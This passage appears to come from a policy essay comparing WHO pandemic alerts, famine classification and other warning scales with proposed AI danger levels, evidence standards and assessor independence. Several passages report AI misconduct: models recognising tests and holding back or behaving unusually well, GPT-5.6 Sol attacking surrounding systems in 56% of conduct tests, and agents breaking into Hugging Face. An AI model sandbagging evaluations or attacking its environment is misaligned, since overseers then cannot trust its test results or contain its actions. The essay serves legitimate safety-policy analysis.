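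The committee may still have had sensible reasons for caution. If a declaration leads neighbours to close their borders, it can cut off supplies and discourage other countries from reporting outbreaks. But if members think a declaration would do more harm than good, they should say so openly and not present that judgement as a finding about the disease.

Another weakness is that a PHEIC can last for years. The polio PHEIC dates from May 2014, and its committee was still meeting in October 2025. Nannini and Burci record that the committee itself had raised concerns about how long the emergency had lasted. Few people can treat the same event as extraordinary for more than a decade. For long-term risks, WHO can instead issue "standing recommendations", which don't require a PHEIC. It first did so in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox, after ending both emergencies.

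### A split committee and an unofficial word

The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. Its members were divided, and several thought it was too early for a PHEIC, given its "restrictive and binary nature". WHO declared no emergency. The committee met again a week later, when there were more than 7,700 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. This time it supported a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day.

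A panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. The panel was more critical of what governments did afterwards, because many waited through February to see what would happen.

Some of them acted only after Tedros used a word with no legal force. The influenza phases did not cover a coronavirus, and the Regulations did not then define "pandemic". On 26 February, Tedros cautioned against using the word for COVID-19. On 11 March, he used it himself. Villarreal compares the two dates:

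| | 26 February 2020 | 11 March 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed infections | 81,109 | 118,319 |
| Confirmed deaths | 2,762 | 4,292 |
| Affected countries | 38 | 114 |
| Affected continents | 6 | 6 |

It is unclear which of these changes prompted the new description. The statement had no legal consequences, but many governments cited it when declaring national emergencies. A later review found that governments were confused about how a PHEIC differed from a pandemic.

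Italy's hospitals were filling up in early March, and ministers elsewhere could see it, so we can't conclude that the word "pandemic" caused the lockdowns. But the formal alarm had been in force for 41 days when the WHO used the word, and it had plainly not led most governments to prepare for a pandemic.

### The case for a middle level

At its January 2020 meeting, the COVID-19 committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. With only two options, a committee that is worried but unsure must either call for a PHEIC, WHO's main alarm, or appear to have decided that there is no emergency. The public may take "not a PHEIC" to mean "nothing to worry about", even when the committee agrees that the situation is urgent, as it did in January 2020.

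A yes-or-no alarm also gives very different events the same label. Villarreal's examples are Zika, which killed few people but caused birth defects, and COVID-19, the worst global health crisis in a century. WHO can still tailor its recommendations to each disease.

There are also good arguments against a middle level. Clare Wenham and colleagues argued against one in *Problems with Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (2021), and a committee reviewing the Regulations that year also advised against grading emergencies. A divided committee might compromise on amber when the evidence justified red, and governments could treat amber as permission to wait. The famine assessments that bunched just below the threshold for Crisis suggest this worry is realistic. A middle level also would not reduce the kind of political pressure that delayed the Ebola declaration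 in 2014.

A middle alert level would probably have helped in January 2020, because the WHO could have used it to issue a public warning a week earlier. It is much less clear that governments would have acted on that warning, since so many did little even after the full emergency declaration.

### The 2024 amendments

Member states considered more than 300 proposed changes to the Regulations between 2022 and 2024. They rejected an "early action alert" for events below the level of a PHEIC and instead created a level above it, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an event must already be a PHEIC and come from a disease that spreads between people or from animals to people. It must also meet four further conditions:

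1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action involving whole governments and societies.

The conditions on health systems and disruption account for severity, which the six phases left out. The 2009 H1N1 virus spread widely enough, but it probably would not have qualified under the new definition once doctors knew how mild most cases were. In late April 2009, however, when the reports from Mexico were alarming, WHO could have argued that the risk was high. The new definition is better than Phase 6's, but WHO still can't know in the first few weeks how severe an outbreak will be.

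The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency through the same process used for a PHEIC, and the resulting recommendations are still not binding. A declaration will have further legal effects for countries that join the separate Pandemic Agreement, once that agreement is in force.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 countries then bound by the Regulations, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. Eleven countries had rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first. The lower house of Germany's parliament has since adopted the amendments, but the upper house also had to consent, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International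 Health Regulations*. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections. The other three countries, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, were on a later timetable because they had rejected an earlier change to the deadlines.

The US government objected in the health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the new rules would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns". Tedros replied that the rejection rested on inaccuracies and that the United States had helped negotiate the text, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*. The adopted text supports Tedros on the main point, since it still defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding. But the fear had some basis in the negotiations. Nannini and Burci mention an early proposal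 to delete the word "non-binding" from the definitions, which member states did not adopt.

### Africa's own alarm

On 13 August 2024, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security". WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) the next day. Africa CDC had gained the power to declare continental emergencies in 2022, after African countries had waited for help with Ebola and then for COVID-19 vaccines. Its director presented the mpox declaration as a way for Africa to act without relying on WHO.

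WHO had announced a week earlier that it would call a committee, so it might well have declared the emergency on the same day even without pressure from Africa CDC. The two agencies soon agreed on a joint response plan for the continent.

Having a second body that can declare an emergency gives some protection against a single official who hesitates. It can also confuse governments if the two bodies disagree, and Africa CDC's criteria are even less settled than WHO's. Its statute does not define a continental emergency, so different groups of experts could use different criteria. The experts who advised on mpox wrote their own definition and criteria in nine areas, including the severity of the disease, the strain on health systems and public fear.

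WHO kept its mpox PHEIC in force until September 2025.

### Ebola in 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola on 15 May 2026, and Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. He was the first Director-General to do so before calling an emergency committee, and he explained that the need for action was urgent (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Africa CDC had declared a continental emergency the day after Tedros's declaration, on the advice of its own experts.

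The evidence was thin by the standard of a famine review. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Uganda had two more confirmed cases, with no apparent link between them. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, health workers were dying, and clusters of deaths had appeared across the province. WHO inferred that the outbreak could be much larger than reported. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus.

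WHO explained its reasoning on each of the three legal conditions, which Mullen and colleagues had found missing from many earlier statements. When a reported case in Kinshasa turned out to be negative, WHO corrected the statement and printed the old wording beneath it, so readers could see what had changed. Readers of the 2025 Gaza report could not see what had changed when its tables didn't match its charts.

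The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. Euronews' *Ebola cases in Congo surpass 12,000 in fastest-growing outbreak* (2026) reported that the total had passed 12,000 nine days later. The outbreak was already the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

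This is weak evidence of whether the early alarm was worthwhile, because nobody knows how many people would have died without it. The virus had been circulating for some time before doctors detected it. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections* (2026) also reported that WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care during the outbreak. One attack in November interrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 people who had contact with patients. A declaration can bring money and attention, but it can't protect vaccination teams on the road or supply a vaccine that doesn't exist.

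### From a ladder to an alarm

WHO moved up through the six phases as a virus spread, whereas it either declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) or doesn't. The main gain is that WHO can act on what it fears will happen. If the old phases had covered Ebola, the outbreak of May 2026 would have been around Phase 4 or 5, and many national plans would have kept their strongest measures for Phase 6. The PHEIC also covers any disease, as well as chemical and radiation accidents, and lets the Director-General weigh severity from the start.

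WHO gave up a good deal of clarity in return. Under the old system, a health ministry could look up in advance what would trigger the next phase, and critics could tell when WHO was late. The word "extraordinary" is too vague to allow either. WHO's six weeks at Phase 5 in 2009 looked odd because Phase 6 was defined so exactly, but the Ebola committee could decline to recommend declaring an emergency three times in 2018 and 2019 without clearly breaking a rule.

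A single alarm also can't show that a situation is getting worse. Ebola was a PHEIC in May 2026, with ten confirmed cases, and was still a PHEIC in November, with more than 11,000. WHO now supplies some of the missing detail separately. In May, it rated the risk high within the affected countries and the region but low for the world. In August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave groups of countries different recommendations according to their risk. These ratings are more useful to a health minister in Kenya or Norway than the word "emergency", though they rarely make headlines.

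AI companies' danger levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, are ordered like the phases, but applying them takes as much judgement as declaring a PHEIC. They also share the main fault of Phase 6, because they grade capability but have names that most people will take to mean how much harm to expect.

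## How much evidence should a declaration about AI require?

It takes less testing to show that a model has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one. Breaking into a well-defended browser once is enough to show that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the skill or may have been given poor tools or too little time. The two findings therefore need different standards of evidence. Ruling out a capability is also getting harder as models become too capable for the tests to measure.

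### Ruling in and ruling out

Researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance out of it "elicitation". Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, one for models with basic tools and prompts and a higher one for models with optimized ones. A tester who has a model for a week will probably get results closer to the lower forecast, while a criminal group that steals the model can keep improving its tools for months.

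Suppose a model with some dangerous capability succeeds on a test half the time, and a model without it succeeds by luck 2% of the time. The tester starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to have the capability or not. After a success, the probability that it does is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02) ≈ 96%.

After a failure, it is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 34%.

The tester would need five independent failures in a row to get down to 3%. Failures are seldom independent, because testers reuse the same tools. If the tools held the model back, the fifth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

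Small samples also rule out very little. When the security company Irregular tested Astra, the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A model able to solve 35% of such challenges would fail all seven about one time in 20. Irregular would have needed about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% sure that the true success rate was below 1%.

Successes can mislead too. A model may have memorized the answer, or a mistake in the setup may have given it a head start, as happened in the British government's test of Astra. Even a real success, which does show a capability, may not show that the model has reached a given danger level. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, refers to "many" hardened systems, so success against one browser is not enough to meet it.

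### Tests that models outgrow

A test can distinguish between strong models only if some of its tasks are too hard for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time.

By early 2026, METR was running short of hard tasks, and for many of its few very long ones it had guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had set a danger threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said confidently whether the model had crossed it. The interval also extends much further above the estimate than below it, so the test was better at setting a lower limit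 on the model's capability than an upper one.

METR returned to the problem in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

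Harder tasks take more effort to build and check. For example, timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and a better model could make the tasks obsolete within months. Tasks that require judgement also need human graders, who may disagree.

Even the pace of past progress is unclear. Newsroom America reports that METR's earlier time horizons doubled every four months, which means eightfold growth in a year. Cotra put the rate from 2019 to 2025 at just under two doublings a year, or less than fourfold growth, and was unsure in January whether it had recently sped up.

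Test scores can also overstate what models do in ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that measured progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other abilities may not have kept pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert one kind of score into another, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

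This is less reassuring for cybersecurity than for most other dangers. An attack on a computer either works or it doesn't, so hacking is much more like programming than like choosing a research direction. Benchmark scores probably reflect a model's hacking ability better than, for example, its ability to help someone plan a biological attack.

### Leaked questions and models that notice the test

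A model may have seen a test's answers during training, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI suspected contamination in Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark, so it built a newer test that was much less likely to have leaked. The new test was narrow, however. According to OpenAI, all 20 software flaws in it came from V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A high score is good evidence of what a model can do with flaws in V8, but much weaker evidence of what it can do with flaws in the software of power stations or banks.

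AI testers can keep their questions secret to prevent leaks, but then outsiders have to trust the score. If testers publish every question, they may have to write a new test. The famine scale avoids this conflict because publishing a malnutrition survey does not change the weight of the children measured next.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. A model that notices might hold back on a test of its abilities, or behave unusually well on a test of its conduct. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a conduct test to see whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. The test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

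OpenAI may have trained Astra to respect limits, as it says. Astra may also have recognized the test as a trap, especially since it was modelled on a widely reported incident. The 56% result is convincing evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol would misbehave under those conditions, while Astra's zero is compatible with both explanations. So the difference between ruling in and ruling out applies to what a model tends to do as well as to what it can do.

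### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

One response to unreliable tests is to measure something more basic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training for most models, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. To calculate the loss, researchers take text the model has not seen and record the probability *p* it gives to each token that comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, so a lower loss means better predictions.

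overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures from the proposal. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model.

Progress has recently been much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

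Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki adds that companies may not be testing for those capabilities today and that models will probably become more aware of being tested. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Loss is attractive mainly because it could warn of a danger that nobody has written a test for.

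Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, summarizes:

1. Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.
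2. A company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
3. A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

Kaplan illustrated the first point with pairs of models whose losses were close but whose scores on an index of overall capability were not.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
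| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Under a limit of 0.90, OpenAI could have built o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5, which was less capable than either. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A regulator tracking only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

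The second drawback is also practical. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it complies with any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

Honest companies can also report different figures for equally good models. Suppose that −log *p* for a whole word adds up to 2. A company that splits the word into two tokens reports an average of 1 per token, and a company that splits it into four reports 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same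 text, but each company currently measures loss on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could put together a shared set of text fairly easily.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't measure progress after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and had asked for other measurements alongside it. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to share data with OpenAI and others, and to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

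On this evidence, loss would be a poor basis for declaring a danger level, because a given loss does not correspond to any particular harm. It would be more useful as a reason to start testing. Famine analysts use maize prices in much the same way. They examine a district more closely when prices rise suddenly, but they do not classify it as being in Famine on price alone, however high.

### Three kinds of evidence

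Individual measures of famine are weak, so the famine scale requires several to agree. A public system for AI could do the same with three kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it is good for | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Comparing a model with earlier ones on many tasks | Leaked answers; tasks tidier than real work |
| Expert-led trials | Checking whether a model can do something close to the real thing | Few cases; results depend on the experts' skill |
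| Real use | Finding out what happens outside the laboratory | Comes late; victims and attackers may not report it |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes expert-led trials in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Researchers then measure how much the model raises the success rate. These trials address a government's concern more directly than a virology quiz does, but they are slow and expensive.

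The evidence that a model is *above* a threshold could then be graded as preliminary if one kind supports the finding, reasonable if two kinds do, and solid if all three do. Four rules would keep the grades from being set too high.

- A result counts only if the public can see what the testers tried and how the model did.
- It must bear on the published definition of the level.
- Several results of the same kind count once.
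- The grade must state whether anyone outside the company produced part of the evidence.

Evidence from real use comes mostly after release, so these grades would share a problem with the death rate in the famine scale. A body that insisted on solid evidence would usually declare a danger level too late, so reasonable evidence should be enough.

Agreement between results is also weaker evidence when they share a source of error. If one team runs both the automated tests and the expert trials with the same tools, a flaw in the tools could affect both. The August 2025 finding of famine in Gaza had this weakness, because its estimate of deaths depended partly on its measure of malnutrition.

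A finding that a model is *below* a threshold would need a stricter standard. Every available kind of evidence should support it, and the testers should show that the model could solve easier tasks in the same setup, to confirm that the setup worked. A second team should also have tested the model with different tools. Even then, a single genuine success by the model could overturn the finding.

### Astra, graded as an illustration

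Nobody has adopted these grades. The table below applies them, as an exercise, to OpenAI's claim that Astra is at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It counts published tests by OpenAI, Irregular and Britain's AISI.

| Date in 2026 | Automated tests | Expert-led trials | Real use | Illustrative grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Mentioned, without results | Expert judgement mentioned, without results | Not yet released | None |
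| 1 September | Large gain on 20 recent flaws; two unknown flaws found | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Not yet released | Reasonable, from the company only |
| 1 December | Also Irregular's challenges and AISI's simulated network | As before, with more detail | Not counted | Reasonable, with outside evidence |

On 7 August, OpenAI cited "preliminary evaluations" and the views of experts, but gave readers no evidence they could grade. It may have had good evidence, and it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It was right to tighten security before it had evidence fit to publish.

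The grade for 1 September is the most debatable. Two kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion, and the two unknown flaws that Astra found in V8 bear directly on the definition. But a strict reader could call the evidence only preliminary, on the grounds that V8, one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems and that the automated test mostly involved known flaws. No grading scheme could settle that dispute unless the definition specified how many systems count as "many".

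By 1 December the evidence was much better, but the main grade had not changed. AISI's exercise added an outside source but not a new kind of evidence, because it was another test without experts guiding the model. Without the note about outside evidence, the grades would not show the most important change of the autumn. Three months of public use may also have produced reports of attacks or newly found flaws, and a full review would include a search for them before deciding whether the evidence was solid.

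### The burden of proof

The evidence is often inconclusive, so someone has to bear the burden of proof. Either a developer must show that its model is below the threshold, or others must show that it is above it.

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is mainly about access. The company has the model, the computing power and the staff, and it earns the profits. Makers of aircraft and medicines already carry this burden. Outsiders usually see far less, and those given access may be unable to publish the evidence that persuaded them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

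The incentives created by the burden of proof matter even more. If others have to prove that a model is dangerous, the company gains from weak testing, because a test that finds nothing leaves the model unrestricted. If the company has to prove that the model is safe, it can't use a weak test to justify releasing the model without extra safeguards, so it has a reason to pay for a better test.

The objection is that even honest developers may be unable to meet this burden. As tests become outdated, companies will fail to rule out more and more dangers, including some that their models don't pose. If every new model is labelled "possibly critical", people can't use the label to tell which models are more dangerous. A small company might also be unable to afford hundreds of expert trials. And a developer can meet the burden with a persuasive document instead of good evidence. Larsen and colleagues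 think a promise to write a viable safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is easier to game than a limit on loss.

There are also good reasons to require proof from whoever declares a danger. A declaration can drive away a company's customers and alarm the public, and people will stop listening to a body that announces dangers it can't demonstrate. The famine scale requires proof, since a lack of data is never enough for a finding of Famine. But a government can exploit that rule by keeping survey teams out, and an AI company could exploit a similar rule by refusing access to its model.

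The burden of proof can fall on different sides for different purposes. A developer might have to show that its model is below a threshold before going without safeguards, while anyone who publicly places the model above the threshold would need at least reasonable evidence. Models that meet neither standard would be "not ruled out", which is where OpenAI put Astra on 7 August. If a developer starts with a 50% chance that its model is above the threshold, the model would have to fail the imaginary test described earlier four independent times to bring that chance below 10%, the cut-off when a missed alarm is nine times as bad as a false one.

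European law already divides the burden in a similar way. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with enough computing power poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest that presumption. A crude, easily obtained measure starts the process, and the party with the best information has to supply the rest of the evidence. Pretraining loss could also serve as the initial measure, perhaps together with a measure of reinforcement learning, since a company could otherwise stay under the threshold, as OpenAI would have done with o3.

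## Who should decide, and how can they be kept independent?

The people who judge a danger level need the power to demand evidence, and nobody who stands to lose from a finding should be able to stop them publishing it. No body that assesses AI models fully meets both conditions. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had unusually close access to the evidence in 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. It published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

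The older systems have the same problem in other forms. The table compares them by who holds the data, who judges it, and who can change or stop what the public reads.

| System | Holds the data | Judges | Can change or stop publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famine scale | Aid agencies and governments | A national working group and, for Famine, the Famine Review Committee | Nobody outside the partnership, though a government can refuse to endorse the result |
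| Climate panel | Researchers, mostly in published studies | Scientists | Governments, for the summary only |
| Nuclear accident scale | The plant's operator and the national regulator | The national regulator | The same government |
| UK terrorism threat level | Intelligence agencies and police | Intelligence analysts | Not ministers, but the evidence stays secret |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, for any non-public information |

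### Governments and the famine scale

National governments usually host the famine scale's working groups, which gives them a say in findings about themselves. In South Sudan in late 2020, the group could not agree after three weeks of work on how many people were in Catastrophe in six counties. According to an account on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, the partners asked on 17 November for an outside quality review. Two days later, the reviewers called in the Famine Review Committee to examine the most worrying county, Pibor. FAO, the UN's food agency, records that the committee studied the group's evidence and other data until 2 December, when the group received the results.

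The committee concluded that famine was likely under way in western Pibor, but the government refused to endorse this. Devex's *In South Sudan, the politicization of famine may hinder a response* reported that the international experts estimated that more than 30,000 people were likely in famine, while the government put the number facing starvation at 11,000. The IPC published the committee's findings anyway. At the government's request, the United States, Britain and the European Union, which paid for the famine scale's work in the country, commissioned an inquiry into the process from HPG, a research group at the think tank ODI.

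Independence from government doesn't always lead to a graver finding. FEWS NET, the American-funded famine warning network, was independent of South Sudan's government. Its *South Sudan Food Security Outlook Update* (2020) explains that its classifications follow the scale's key rules but do not necessarily reflect the consensus of national partners. Using data from October, FEWS NET (2020) named Pibor as the area of greatest concern, but judged that malnutrition and deaths had probably not reached the famine thresholds. The committee reached a graver finding a few weeks later.

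Ethiopia's government objected more broadly in June 2021, when IPC's *5.5 Million People in Tigray and Neighbouring Zones of Afar and Amhara* put over 350,000 people in Catastrophe, the most since Somalia's famine of 2011. The government questioned the survey methods and the analysts' transparency, and complained of too little consultation, The New Arab reported. The Algemeiner's *About 350,000 People in Ethiopia’s Tigray in Famine* (2021) noted that the analysis came out without the government's endorsement. It also quoted the UN's aid chief, Mark Lowcock, as saying "There is famine now in Tigray," but the analysts had placed people in Catastrophe without classifying any area as in Famine. In July, the Famine Review Committee projected a medium to high risk of famine in three of four scenarios, according to FSIN, a network that compiles data on food crises.

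The partnership does not appear to have published another classification of Tigray before the war there ended in November 2022. Even if a government can't stop one report, it can prevent the next by closing roads or refusing permits.

Reuters reported that Sudan's army-led government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, accusing it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. A day later, the committee published findings of famine in five areas. It could do so because aid agencies had their own data and it did not need the government's agreement. But the withdrawal deprived future analyses of whatever ministry staff had contributed, including access to places the army controlled.

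In all three countries, outsiders could overrule the government's judgement more easily than they could replace the data it controlled. An AI company has more control over the evidence than any of these governments did, because outsiders have no equivalent of refugee interviews or satellite photographs for checking a model in training.

### The funder's influence

Sudan's ministers have no say over FEWS NET's findings, but the United States pays for the famine warning network, which it set up after the Ethiopian famine of the mid-1980s. In December 2024, FEWS NET warned of famine in northern Gaza. Jack Lew, the American ambassador to Israel, publicly criticized the warning for using outdated population figures. The Associated Press reported that USAID, the American aid agency that funded the network, asked FEWS NET to withdraw the alert, which it did within days.

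Lew may have been right about the population. People were leaving the area quickly, and a wrong population figure can cause a crisis to be classified as a famine. But when a funder asks for a correction, readers can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or gave in to pressure. The Famine Review Committee could have examined the same complaint in public without the same risk to its own budget.

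A month later, the new American administration froze most foreign aid. FEWS NET stopped work and its website went offline. It resumed only part of its service around the middle of 2025. As far as anyone has shown, officials were not punishing the network for a finding, but analysts in many countries lost one of their main sources in the middle of several emergencies. Having several funders, or funding guaranteed for years ahead, would have partly protected the network from both kinds of interference.

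### Line-by-line approval

Scientists write the climate panel's full reports from largely public research, and governments accept the chapters as a whole. But government delegates approve the summary for policymakers, the part most people read, line by line and by consensus. Authors are present to reject any wording that contradicts the chapters.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation for the 2014 report on reducing emissions, and attended the approval session in Berlin that April. In an open letter to the session's organizers, he wrote that delegates approved the summary's section on that subject only after the authors had deleted almost 75% of it, including nearly all the explanations and examples. The same governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, so a sentence about which kinds of treaty had worked could help or harm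 a government's negotiating position.

The full chapter kept the deleted material, so anyone can still compare it with the summary, which limits the damage considerably. Approval also helps, because a government that has accepted every line can't easily dismiss the summary later. Both benefits depend on the evidence being public before the negotiation starts. If delegates had held the only copies of the research, nobody else could have known what the summary left out.

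### Japan's rating of its own accident

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped create the scale and passes on the ratings, but each country rates its own events.

An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The next day, Japan's nuclear safety agency gave the accident a provisional rating of 4, which means local consequences. By 15 March, the head of France's nuclear regulator was publicly calling it a 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. By then, Japanese authorities had estimated that the plant had released 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels of radioactivity, well above the several tens of thousands at which level 7 begins.

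Part of the delay was probably unavoidable, because instruments at the plant had lost power and estimating how much radioactive material has escaped can take weeks. But Seiji Shiroya, a member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, told *The New York Times* that an immediate level 7 rating could have caused panic. That risk may be a good reason to word an announcement carefully, but it has no bearing on how much radiation escaped. The agency that issued the ratings also belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. Japan replaced the agency with a more independent regulator in 2012.

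Although the French regulator had no staff inside the plant, its rating in the first week was closer to the final one. It knew how reactors fail, had seen the explosions on television, and had less to lose from a high rating.

### Analysts instead of ministers

In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, rather than ministers, sets the threat level for international terrorism. The centre is based at the security service, MI5, and its analysts come from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments. The five levels run from "low" to "critical", which means that an attack is highly likely in the near future. Ministers may announce a change in the level, and they decide on much of the response.

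The colour-coded terrorism alert system that the United States introduced in 2002 shows why independence matters. Political appointees set the level. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in 2009 that senior colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 presidential election. Ridge wondered whether their motive was political, which others involved denied. The level did not change, but voters had no way to tell whether a warning was honest or politically motivated.

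British analysts are tempted instead to keep the threat level high, because a bomb at "low" could end careers, while a quiet month at "severe" would bring them little blame. The level did not fall below "substantial", the middle level, for nearly two decades after it was first announced publicly in August 2006. The threat may have been that high, but the public can't check, because the analysts publish only the level and a short explanation and keep the intelligence secret. People accept the level largely because they trust the institution.

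### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic raises a similar question of trust. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, which could leave less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly to help analyse the data.

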